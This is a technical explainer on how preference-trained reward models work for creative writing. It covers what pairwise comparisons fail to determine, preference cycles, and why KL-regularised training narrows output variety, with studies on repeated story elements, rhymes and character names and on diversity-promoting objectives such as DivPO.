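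### One unknown constant for each prompt

In most datasets, both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt x. Suppose someone takes a fitted judge r(x, y) and adds an amount c(x) that can differ between prompts but is the same for every answer to one prompt. The gap between two answers a and b becomes

[ r(x, a) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, b) + c(x) ] = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all predicted win rates unchanged, because the constant cancels when two rewards are compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, makes the same point about reward models, whose training data constrain only the differences between rewards within a prompt.

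Take two prompts, one for a haiku about rain and one for the opening of a thriller. Readers prefer the first haiku to the second 73% of the time, and the first thriller to the second at the same rate. Both of these judges fit the data perfectly:

| Output | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First haiku | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second haiku | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First thriller | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Second thriller | 0.5 | 5.5 |

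Judge 2 gives the same scores as Judge 1, except that it adds 5 to both thrillers. Judge 1 ranks the first haiku above everything else, while Judge 2 ranks it below both thrillers. The two judges have the same loss on every possible within-prompt comparison, so more data of the same kind would never show which is right.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a set of items can be ranked only if a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other. No chain connects the haiku to the thrillers. Even stories written for the same prompt may be unconnected, if readers compare the first with the second and the third with the fourth but never compare a story from one pair with a story from the other.

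A neural network will still output a definite number for every haiku and thriller. These scores can look comparable across prompts because similar prompts will probably get similar scores. But no comparison tested the offsets between prompts, and those offsets could reflect something as irrelevant as the network's starting weights.

### Where the constant cancels and where it does harm

Pairwise comparisons don't determine the constant that can be added to every reward for a given prompt, but much of ordinary training doesn't depend on it. Picking the best of several answers to one prompt depends only on their ranking, and group advantages depend only on the differences between their rewards.

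It also cancels in the objective with a KL penalty. The policy that maximises that objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^( r(x, y) / β ) over every possible output, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies both the top and Z(x) by e^( c(x) / β ), so the policy stays the same. Two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt are therefore equivalent for this kind of training.

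Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation on this equivalence. Rearranging the formula gives

r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a story prompt, because that would require summing over every possible story. But β · ln Z(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when the method compares two of them. Because it cancels, the resulting policy's implied rewards aren't comparable across prompts either.

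The constant causes problems when a decision depends on scores from different prompts. For example, if a developer publishes only outputs that score above 5, none of the four outputs qualifies under Judge 1, but both thrillers do under Judge 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that uses such as safety gating, which blocks outputs below a cutoff, and routing, which decides which model handles a request, need a separate calibration step.

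Filtering training data has the same problem. A developer who used Judge 2 to keep the top half of the four outputs would keep both thrillers and discard the better haiku. Keeping the top half for each prompt avoids this, but it also keeps outputs for prompts where every output is bad.

Things get worse if the model can choose its own task. The constant cancels in training because the policy can't change which prompts it gets. If a writing assistant can pick between the haiku and the thriller, c(x) becomes part of what it can increase, and under Judge 2 it would learn to always pick the thriller. (If the user had typed "Write anything", both outputs would answer the same prompt, and readers could compare them directly.)

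A few absolute judgments can fix the scale. Zhao and colleagues use paintings whose ratings experts closely agree on as anchors. A painting with comparison score q gets a final score of 1 + 4 · σ(a·q + b), where a and b are fitted to the anchors. The ratings thus determine what a score of 4 means, while most of the ordering still comes from the comparisons. Two methods of turning the comparisons into scores differed by 0.157 points on average with anchors and 0.282 without them.

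Labels can serve a similar purpose for text. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds labels of good, normal or bad to preference data, partly because ordinary reward models give no trusted threshold for acceptable quality. Across four judge sizes, adding the labels changed average accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points. The effect is small, but these benchmarks mostly test whether a judge ranks outputs correctly, which doesn't require an absolute scale.

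### What a gap of one point measures

Comparisons also don't determine the unit of the scale. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 between two outputs' scores means that people choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, however large the difference in quality. If careful readers pick the ghost story over the fable 88% of the time and distracted readers pick it 73% of the time, the fitted gap between the same two stories is 2 for the first group and 1 for the second.

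*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as η + k·Δ, where Δ is the difference in value that a person would find after full consideration, k is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a bias unrelated to value, such as a liking for a familiar format. An even split can therefore mean that two stories are equally good, or that one is much better in a way readers rarely notice, and the Bradley-Terry model treats these cases alike. For example, a mystery with a plot hole might do as well as a sound one if most readers skim the ending.

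People differ greatly in consistency, at least on simple tasks. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slope relating the true difference to the log-odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people. For a difference of one step, those slopes correspond to choosing correctly about 61% and 94% of the time.

Response times gave some information that the choices did not. The average fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences, so a quick answer suggested a large difference. Annotation platforms could easily record response times, but they would probably be less useful for fiction, where they also depend on the length of the stories and how fast people read.

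Outputs can also differ in how much their perceived quality varies from one judgment to the next. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens. The first beats the second 71% of the time and the third beats the first 71% of the time, yet one gap in quality is one and a half times the other. The larger gap is between the specimens whose perceived quality varies more.

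The unit matters in training because it interacts with the KL penalty. In the formula for π*, a reward gap of g multiplies the relative odds of two outputs by e^(g/β). With β at 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies them by about 7 and a gap of 2 by about 55, so prompts with more consistent annotators change the policy more. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation removes this effect, but it gives distracted readers' verdicts as much weight as careful readers' and still doesn't recover how much better one story was.

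If readers are unanimous, the log-odds are infinite, and fitting keeps pushing the two scores apart. This is normal for language models, since a pair compared by only one person always has a win rate of 0% or 100%. The gap between the scores then depends on how the network generalises from other pairs and when training stops.

### When no scores fit

Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce people's choices. Suppose that readers prefer story A to story B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.847, and the three add up to 2.54. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sum would be

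[ r(A) − r(B) ] + [ r(B) − r(C) ] + [ r(C) − r(A) ] = 0

for any scores at all. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model expects A to beat C about 84% of the time, but here A wins only 30%. The best it can do is give all three the same score and predict an even split for every pair, which discards three clear preferences.

Readers' combined preferences can form a cycle even if each reader ranks the stories consistently. If three equal groups of readers hold the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 67% of the time. Consistent readers can't produce a cycle with a higher rate for all three pairs, because any ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. If all three rates were 70%, some readers' own preferences would have to be cyclic, perhaps because they judged one pair on prose and another on plot.

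The sum can also give the wrong ranking when the majority picks the better output in each pair. In an example from Xing, A is the best of three outputs and C the worst, but people notice the difference between B and C far more easily than the other two differences. With win rates of about 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C and 88% for B over C, the fitted scores put B first. The same reversal put the comedy above the ghost story earlier, but the cause here is uneven attention rather than a difference in taste.

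Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no scores could represent it. Random error alone would produce 2.5% on average and rarely more than 3.5%. The best-fitting scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, compared with about 0.12 bits in the 70% cycle above.

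So cycles seem to exist in real preferences but have little effect there. The result was also weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side. These votes are pooled across many prompts to rank whole models, so they don't measure how common cycles are among stories written for one prompt, where readers might switch criteria more often.

### Training without scores

One response is to stop using scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, the judge takes two outputs and returns the probability that the first beats the second. Training becomes a game between two policies, each trying to produce outputs that beat the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. In symbols, the method looks for the policy π that maximises

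min over π′ of P( π beats π′ )

which is its win rate against its toughest opponent π′. In the 70% cycle, the solution is to produce each story a third of the time. An opponent that always answers with A then wins 70% of the time against B, 30% against C and half the time against A, which averages to 50%. The same is true for B and C, so no opponent can do better than break even.

Using a full table of win rates handles cycles properly, but it requires many more comparisons. Fang and colleagues point out that the table has n(n − 1)/2 independent entries for n items, while Bradley-Terry scores have n − 1. For 64 outputs, that is 2,016 win rates compared with 63 independent scores. Developers can reduce the work by comparing only a sample of the pairs, but this makes the estimates noisier.

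Zhao and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used a model to judge unlabeled paintings. Comparing every pair would have taken about 4.5 million model calls. They cut this to about 31,000 by comparing each new image with 10 others from a pool of 50, but this method turns the comparisons back into scores.

Training is also harder to keep stable, because the opponent changes as the policy does. If each side switches to whatever beats the other's latest output, they cycle from A to C to B and back to A forever. An equilibrium also doesn't protect minority tastes. If 51% of readers prefer the ghost story to each alternative, the equilibrium is to write it every time. The small losses in the Arena votes suggest that cycles alone are a weak reason to accept these drawbacks. Another option is to keep the usual training loop and reward each output by its win rate against the others in its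 group.

### Comparing a haiku with a thriller

The per-prompt constant exists because people compare only answers to the same prompt. Comparing answers to different prompts, such as a haiku and a thriller, would link the two scales. Sun and colleagues argue that the theory does not require both outputs to share a prompt, and that mixing prompts can improve the data.

The researchers argue that annotators make fewer mistakes when two outputs differ more in quality. Two answers from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good. In a worked example, annotators label 67.5% of such pairs correctly, and doubling the spread in quality raises this to 77.8%. Under fairly general assumptions, the researchers prove that pairing answers from different prompts increases the expected difference in quality, and with it the share of correct labels.

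The researchers tested this with six language models on two datasets of chatbot conversations, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Judges trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons were better at picking the best of 500 answers than judges trained on the same number of within-prompt comparisons. The benefit was largest when the two answers to each prompt were close in quality, and it shrank when the best of ten answers was paired with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs resembled the close ones, which suggests that ordinary datasets could benefit from cross-prompt comparisons.

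This is good evidence for chatbot answers, but the design leaves out the main difficulty with creative work, which is that answers to unrelated prompts may not be comparable. The annotator was an existing reward model that scored every answer on one scale, so it could always pick the better of two answers, even when their prompts were unrelated. If that model had learned from within-prompt comparisons, its offsets between prompts would have been arbitrary too. The test couldn't reveal this because it only measured how the new judges ranked answers to the same prompt.

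A reader asked whether a haiku or a thriller is better would have to decide what "better" means. The haiku might be a better example of its form, while the thriller is more fun to read. Suppose 60% of readers would choose the thriller in any such comparison. A judge trained on these comparisons would learn to score thrillers about 0.4 points higher than haiku, but it would learn nothing about which haiku is best.

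The same problem affects the theorem. Mixing prompts increases the expected gap only because prompts differ in the average quality of their answers, or in how much that quality varies. Some of the extra correct labels therefore reflect which prompt tends to get better answers, and that information cancels in training. These labels can still help if the same features separate good answers from bad ones on every prompt, as may be the case for harmlessness. A reader's reasons for choosing a thriller over a haiku, such as suspense, are less likely to help in choosing between two haiku.

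Comparisons across similar tasks are more promising. In *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products* (Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, 2004), 13 experts rated the creativity of pieces that American eighth-graders had written for many different school assignments. The reliability of the pooled ratings was 0.940 for 103 stories, 0.957 for 103 personal narratives and 0.868 for 102 poems. Experts can evidently rank stories on a common scale even when the stories answer different prompts.

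Those figures overstate how well any two judges agree. Hennessey and colleagues give the reliability of n judges as n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r), where r is the average correlation between two of them. By that formula, a reliability of 0.868 from 13 judges implies a correlation of only about 0.34 for the poems. Baer and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66, but from three randomly chosen pairs of judges. They also attribute the high reliability to the students' unusually wide range of ability, which fits the argument that larger differences are easier to judge. Stories from one language model would probably be much closer in quality.

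The experts rated poems, stories and narratives separately, so the study doesn't support comparing a poem with a story. A direct test would collect human comparisons between answers to different creative prompts, both within and across genres. It would then check whether training judges on these comparisons makes them better at predicting which of two answers to the same prompt people prefer.

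## Why maximising one score produces few different answers

Even if a judge scores every story correctly, training could still produce a model that writes only one story for each prompt. The reward r(x, y) evaluates a single output, so it contains no information about what else the policy writes for the same prompt.

If each of the four stories deserves a 7, a policy that writes each of them a quarter of the time earns an average reward of 7, and so does a policy that always writes the ghost story. If the ghost story deserves 7.1 instead, the even mixture earns 7.025 and the repetitive policy earns 7.1, so repetition is strictly better even though every score is accurate. This happens because variety is a property of a set of outputs, and a score for one output can't measure it.

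A person who asks for one story may never notice the loss of variety, because the story is good, but a teacher whose thirty students each ask for one will notice at once. Researchers call this loss diversity collapse or, more often, mode collapse.

### Equal rewards and no penalty

When the reward is pass or fail and training has no KL penalty, every policy whose outputs all pass gets the maximum reward, as Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. A policy that always repeats one passing answer therefore gets the same reward as one that spreads its outputs evenly over a thousand passing answers.

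The objective gives no reason to drop any good answer, but the usual algorithms tend to drop them anyway. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analysed a policy that chooses among several good answers, each worth 1, and one bad answer worth 0. The policy keeps a number θ_i for each answer and picks that answer with probability p_i = e^(θ_i) / Σ e^(θ_j). REINFORCE, the most basic algorithm of this family, samples an answer and raises its probability in proportion to the reward. On average, one step changes θ_i by an amount proportional to

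p_i · ( r_i − r̄ )

where r̄ is the policy's average reward.

Suppose the policy writes the ghost story 50% of the time, the comedy 30% and an unreadable jumble 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so each good story scores 0.2 above it. The ghost story's θ rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 units and the comedy's by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The two stories get the same reward, but the policy samples the ghost story more often, so training reinforces it more often. This widens its lead and gives it a larger share of the next updates.

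*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the same relation for continuous training and describes a feedback loop in which one answer's lead grows exponentially. The growth is exponential only if the advantage of a good answer stays constant. In the example, that advantage equals the chance of writing the jumble, which training drives toward zero, so the loop slows as failures disappear.

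Once the model stops producing bad stories, the average update is zero and the probabilities of the good stories drift at random. REINFORCE still raises the probability of whichever story it samples, and nothing pulls the probabilities back toward an even split. GRPO makes no update when all the rewards in a group are equal, so it moves the good stories' probabilities apart only while some groups still contain a bad story.

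Dang and colleagues state a theorem that, with small enough steps, both algorithms end on a single answer with probability 1. The proof requires a bound on the average of e^(−u), where u is the change in the leading answer's lead, but one line bounds the average of e^u instead. For REINFORCE, the safer claim is that the policy spends nearly all its time close to one answer, which may occasionally change.

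Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy to move around a two-dimensional grid with four equally high peaks of reward. The policy put most of its probability on a single peak, even though training included a bonus for exploration.

### What the KL penalty preserves

The penalty for moving away from the reference model changes the answer, because the objective now has exactly one best policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. For a single prompt, take the derivative of the objective with respect to the probability of each output y, and add a constant λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1. At the optimum,

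r(y) − β · ( ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the formula from the previous section:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^( r(y)/β ) / Z

Dymetman shows that the objective for any policy π equals β · ( ln Z − KL( π ‖ π* ) ), so every policy other than π* gives it a lower value.

If two stories have equal rewards, the formula multiplies both of their reference probabilities by the same factor, so a 60–40 split in the reference model stays 60–40 for any value of β. Dang and colleagues prove the same for REINFORCE with the penalty, if training converges.

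The KL penalty protects whatever variety the reference model had, but it can't add any. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even equal rewards therefore tend to produce narrow policies. If the ghost story and the comedy earn equal rewards and the reference model writes the ghost story 95% of the time, the best policy does too, and weakening the penalty doesn't make the comedy more likely.

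Stories usually receive unequal rewards, and the penalty then does much less to preserve variety. Suppose the reference model writes the ghost story with probability 0.6 and the comedy with probability 0.4, and the judge scores the comedy 0.1 points higher. With β at 0.02, the comedy's weight is 0.4 × e^(0.1/0.02) = 0.4 × 148.4 = 59.4, and the ghost story's is 0.6. The comedy's probability is 59.4 / (59.4 + 0.6), or 99%.

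| β | Factor by which the comedy's odds rise | Chance of the comedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 64% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 83% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.99% |

As GX-Chen and colleagues put it, linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With β at 0.02, each story keeps at least a 10% chance only if the comedy scores no more than 0.036 points below the other story and no more than 0.052 points above it. Few judges are accurate to a twentieth of a point, so a scoring error could easily decide which story the model mostly produces.

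Dymetman gives another reason why a weak penalty can narrow a policy even when the good answers have equal rewards. A real network usually can't represent the ideal policy, so training can only approximate it. His example has five outputs, three of which pass. One candidate policy fails 7% of the time but keeps the passing answers in nearly their original proportions. Another fails only 2% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Under his formula, these numbers give the repetitive candidate the higher score whenever β, the weight of the penalty, is below about 0.064, because the extra penalty for losing variety is then smaller than the gain from failing less often.

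A stronger penalty helps keep outputs varied. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that without a penalty, the variety of outputs kept falling during training. Adding one preserved some variety but lowered accuracy on the training tasks.

Penalising a model for moving away from a reference model works well when the reference is already varied and competent, but badly when the model still has a lot to learn, since learning requires moving away from the reference. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalties of up to β = 0.3 on a small Qwen model. On a task called PantryPlan, the strongest penalty gave a diversity score of 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time. On MathIR, the same penalty limited that success rate to 20.7%, compared with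 81.6% for a method that replays good solutions found earlier in training.

### How a slim majority becomes a near-certainty

The 0.1-point edge could be a judge's error, but a perfectly fitted judge can cause the same collapse when readers disagree. Suppose a share p of readers prefer the ghost story and the rest prefer the comedy. A Bradley-Terry judge that matches this split exactly scores the ghost story higher by ln( p / (1 − p) ). Putting that gap into the formula for the best policy multiplies the ghost story's odds by

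( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) states this as a power law, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β). According to the paper, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises readers' preferences to between the 10th and 100th power.

If the reference model writes both stories equally often, the trained policy writes the more popular one this often:

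| Readers' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 0.1, a 55–45 split of opinion becomes a split of roughly 88–12 in the policy's output, so the 45% of readers who prefer the comedy rarely get it. The output matches the split of opinion only at β = 1.

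The same thing happens with small choices of wording. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that people like about equally. Even a slight preference for one can make the trained model use it nearly every time.

Amplifying the majority is sometimes right. If 80% of annotators say 17 + 25 is 42, the model should answer 42 every time, because the other 20% made a mistake. Slocum and colleagues accept this. In the chatbot dataset they trained on, annotators disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is thought to be random error. The formula doesn't distinguish error from taste, so a setting that removes factual errors also removes the stories the minority prefers.

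The researchers blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, which may seem strange, since without any penalty the best policy would write the more popular story every time. Their argument depends on splitting the penalty into two parts:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = −H(π) − E[ ln π_ref(y) ]

H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, and E is the average over the policy's own outputs. The first part rewards variety and the second rewards staying close to what the reference model would write. One coefficient, β, controls both, so a developer can't increase the reward for variety without also holding the policy closer to the reference. Researchers have proposed several changes to the objective, including separating the two parts.

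Many users try a simpler remedy: raising the temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities for each next token. Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The model kept reusing the same name for the doctor, who is Dr. Amelia in both printed examples. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied more, but one story broke down into non-words and fragments of code. Temperature acts on every token separately, so raising it makes misspellings more likely as well as new plots.

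In extreme cases, no available temperature is high enough to make the choices even. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among several options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. On some prompts the favored option led by more than 14 on the logarithmic scale, or odds of over a million to one. A temperature of 2 would halve that lead, but the odds would still be about 1,100 to one.

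### Annotators' liking for familiar text

So far, the readers have really preferred some stories to others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators also favour familiar-sounding text, and that this "typicality bias" would narrow a model's output even if the stories were equally good. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have met before and find text more convincing when it is easy to process.

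To model the bias, they write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the output's real quality and ε(x) is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. The middle term uses the reference model's own probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

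π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · e^( r_true(x, y)/β )

Without the bias, two equally good stories keep their reference proportions. The bias makes the policy raise those proportions to a power greater than 1, which increases the share of whichever story was already more common. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.02, the power is 6, and a 60–40 split becomes 92–8.

The researchers looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and found that people tended to rate the more predictable response as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

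This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show how strong the bias is for fiction. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clear answer may be both more helpful and more predictable, so part of the estimate could reflect quality. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so developers can't calculate the amount of collapse by putting 0.57 into the exponent. Having readers compare stories that independent judges consider equally good would be a more direct test.

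If the bias is real, collecting more comparisons won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about large preference datasets, since a judge that fits annotators' choices perfectly also reproduces their liking for conventional text. The same study found that some models, on some datasets, produced more varied outputs than the human texts they were meant to match, and that fine-tuning on examples could correct either too little or too much variety.

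Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several responses with a probability for each. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary prompting and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Much of the variety evidently survives training but is unlikely to appear when someone asks for a single answer. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports similar results from simply requesting many answers at once, so the gain may not come from the stated probabilities.

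### Elias in the lighthouse

The lighthouse in the ghost story is a very common choice. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They sent each model five versions of the same request, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each.

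Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, the word "keeper" in 48.1% and a character called Elias in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

Lighthouse stories in the training data don't seem to explain the pattern in OLMo 3, which Hamilton and Mimno could check because its training data is public. The 11 words were rare in its pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns language. They were also uncommon in the much smaller datasets used afterwards to shape the model's behavior, where only 3.8% of stories contained any of them.

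The share of stories containing the words rose through the later stages, from 3.0% in the data for supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in the data for DPO and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. This pattern fits the idea that preference training amplifies a small tendency, and a small difference in reward can be enough to do this. If a reference model wrote such stories 3.8% of the time, a reward advantage of 0.1 with β at 0.02 would raise the figure to about 85%.

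But the study does not establish the cause. The percentages by stage describe the training data, not what the model wrote after each stage. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, and leaves a gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper as a safe option. They leave that question to future work. Sampling stories from OLMo after each stage of training would show when Elias starts to appear, and training it without the lighthouse stories would show whether they matter. The other three models' training data isn't public, so even a clear answer for OLMo might not apply to them.

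### A million poems

Poems show similar repetition even when the prompts vary. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated about 1.1 million poems with 16 open-weight models. The prompts combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects, and language models wrote the prompts so that no single wording would dominate.

Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other frequent words varied by model. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and the Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, while no other model used "plea" in more than 2%. Two poems about the same subject shared the most vocabulary when they were haiku and the least when they were couplets.

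The models can also produce a much wider range of rhymes than they usually do. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words, yet the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model. The figure was 12% in a collection of published human poems, but that collection had only 1,442 poems and a different mix of forms and subjects, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

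From the formula for the best policy, we would expect a long tail of rare words and rhymes. The formula multiplies probabilities without setting any of them to zero, so an unusual rhyme becomes rarer but stays possible. The study tested only finished models, so it can't confirm that reward training caused the concentration. Comparing them with the same models before preference training would be more informative.

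### Banning the favorite names

Character names are easier to count than plots. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) covers 44,782 stories that 20 models wrote in English, Spanish, French and German. In the main experiment, each prompt supplied five pictures or words that the story had to include, so the models had some help in varying the content.

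The researchers measured the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. If name i appears c_i times among N characters, this chance is

Σ c_i · (c_i − 1) / ( N · (N − 1) )

It averaged 7.3% when the models chose names freely. A model's most common name typically went to more than a fifth of its characters. Leo accounted for 16.6% of the characters in French stories but 0.7% of births in France, so the popularity of names in real life doesn't fully explain the repetition.

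Telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help, but giving each model a list of its 20 most common names to avoid cut the chance of a match to about 1.6%. The models then began to repeat new names. Gemma used Hemlock 44 times, and Llama 3.3, which had rarely named its characters, called 78 of them Zorvath. The share of English characters with names found in an official register of real names fell from 52% to 20%.

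The researchers call this displacement, and it is a problem for any fixed list of forbidden words. Banning the most common name leaves the rest of a concentrated distribution in place, so the next most common name replaces it. The ban still reduced the overall chance of a match by more than three quarters.

The best method in the study kept a running count of the names a model had used across all its stories. The model wrote each story with blanks for the names and proposed several sets of names to fill them, and the program rejected any set containing a name that had already become common. The chance of a match fell to 0.4%. Unlike a score for a single story, the count includes the model's earlier stories, so it can show when a name such as Elias is being overused.

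## Training objectives that reward variety

Counting names after each story addresses one symptom of diversity collapse. Developers can also change the training so that several good answers to a prompt stay likely. Some methods change which outputs the model learns from, and others change the quantity that training maximises.

### Preferring a rare good story to a common poor one

Preference training often pairs the highest-scoring output for a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which instead uses the most unusual high-scoring output as the winner and the most typical low-scoring output as the loser. An output counts as high-scoring if its score falls within the top ρ of the score range, and as low-scoring if it falls within the bottom ρ, where ρ is a set fraction. Training then proceeds as in ordinary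 DPO.

Suppose the judge gives two lighthouse stories 8.0 and 7.8, a comedy about geese 7.5, a muddled lighthouse story 4.4 and a muddled space opera 4.0. Ordinary pairing prefers the best lighthouse story to the space opera, which teaches the model to write about lighthouses. With ρ at 20%, stories above 7.2 can win and stories below 4.8 can lose. DivPO picks the most unusual story from the first group as the winner and the least unusual from the second as the loser, so it prefers the comedy to the muddled lighthouse story. An output can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because its words are rare among the outputs, or because another language model picks it as the most different.

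In one test, models generated 10,000 people, each with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than a tenth of them Astrid. On average, 54.1% of the values were distinct after DivPO, compared with 8.5% after ordinary DPO on freshly sampled outputs. A reward model scored both sets of outputs about equally. The abstract's "45.6% more diverse" is the gap in percentage points. However, this measure would count an invented name such as Zorvath as variety.

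The abstract also reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity, but that figure comes from lists of five keywords for a story title, where the quality score fell by 6.4%. The gain was much smaller for actual stories. When an untrained Llama model turned such keywords into one-paragraph stories, DivPO's keywords led to 15% more distinct words than DPO's, and the quality score fell by about 2%.

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, change how much each pair counts. They used stories from a Reddit forum where many people answer the same prompt and readers vote on the results. A separate model turns each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning or style. A story's deviation δ is its average distance from the other stories for its prompt, and the researchers multiply the DPO loss by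 the winner's deviation:

loss = −δ_w · ln σ( β · ln( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β · ln( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) )

Here y_w is the winning story and y_l the losing one. The researchers rescale the deviations so that the most typical story for a prompt has weight 0 and the average weight is 1. Four stories with deviations of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 could get weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3, so training would ignore both typical stories even when they won. This probably explains why the quality score fell when each prompt had at most four stories. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced variety.

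The evaluators, five of the paper's authors, read summaries of stories in sets of four and compared the sets without knowing which model had written them. They judged the new model's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time, and said it contained the best story 68% of the time, against 24% for GPT-4o. When comparing the new model with ordinary DPO, they judged the new model's set more varied 62% of the time and DPO's 26%, but the new model's lead on quality was not statistically significant. Their agreement about variety in the DPO comparison was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

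The evidence that the weighting helps is weaker than the evidence that the model beats GPT-4o. Ordinary DPO on the same Reddit stories also produced more variety than the commercial models, so much of the gain may come from the training data.

Some variety may also come from drifting away from the prompt. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now", all four of GPT-4o's stories were about someone newly promoted or crowned who doubts their ability. The new model wrote about a president, a bear prince, a couple sheltering from a storm and a child who meets spirits while diving. The one-sentence summaries of the last two don't mention a king.

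When Chung and colleagues applied both methods to the Reddit data, their weighting gave more variety than DivPO's way of choosing pairs. But that data was fixed, so the comparison didn't cover the version of DivPO that samples new outputs during training. That version can adjust when the model starts to overproduce a new kind of output, because those outputs become typical and are more likely to be the rejected ones in later pairs.

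### Separate settings for variety and familiarity

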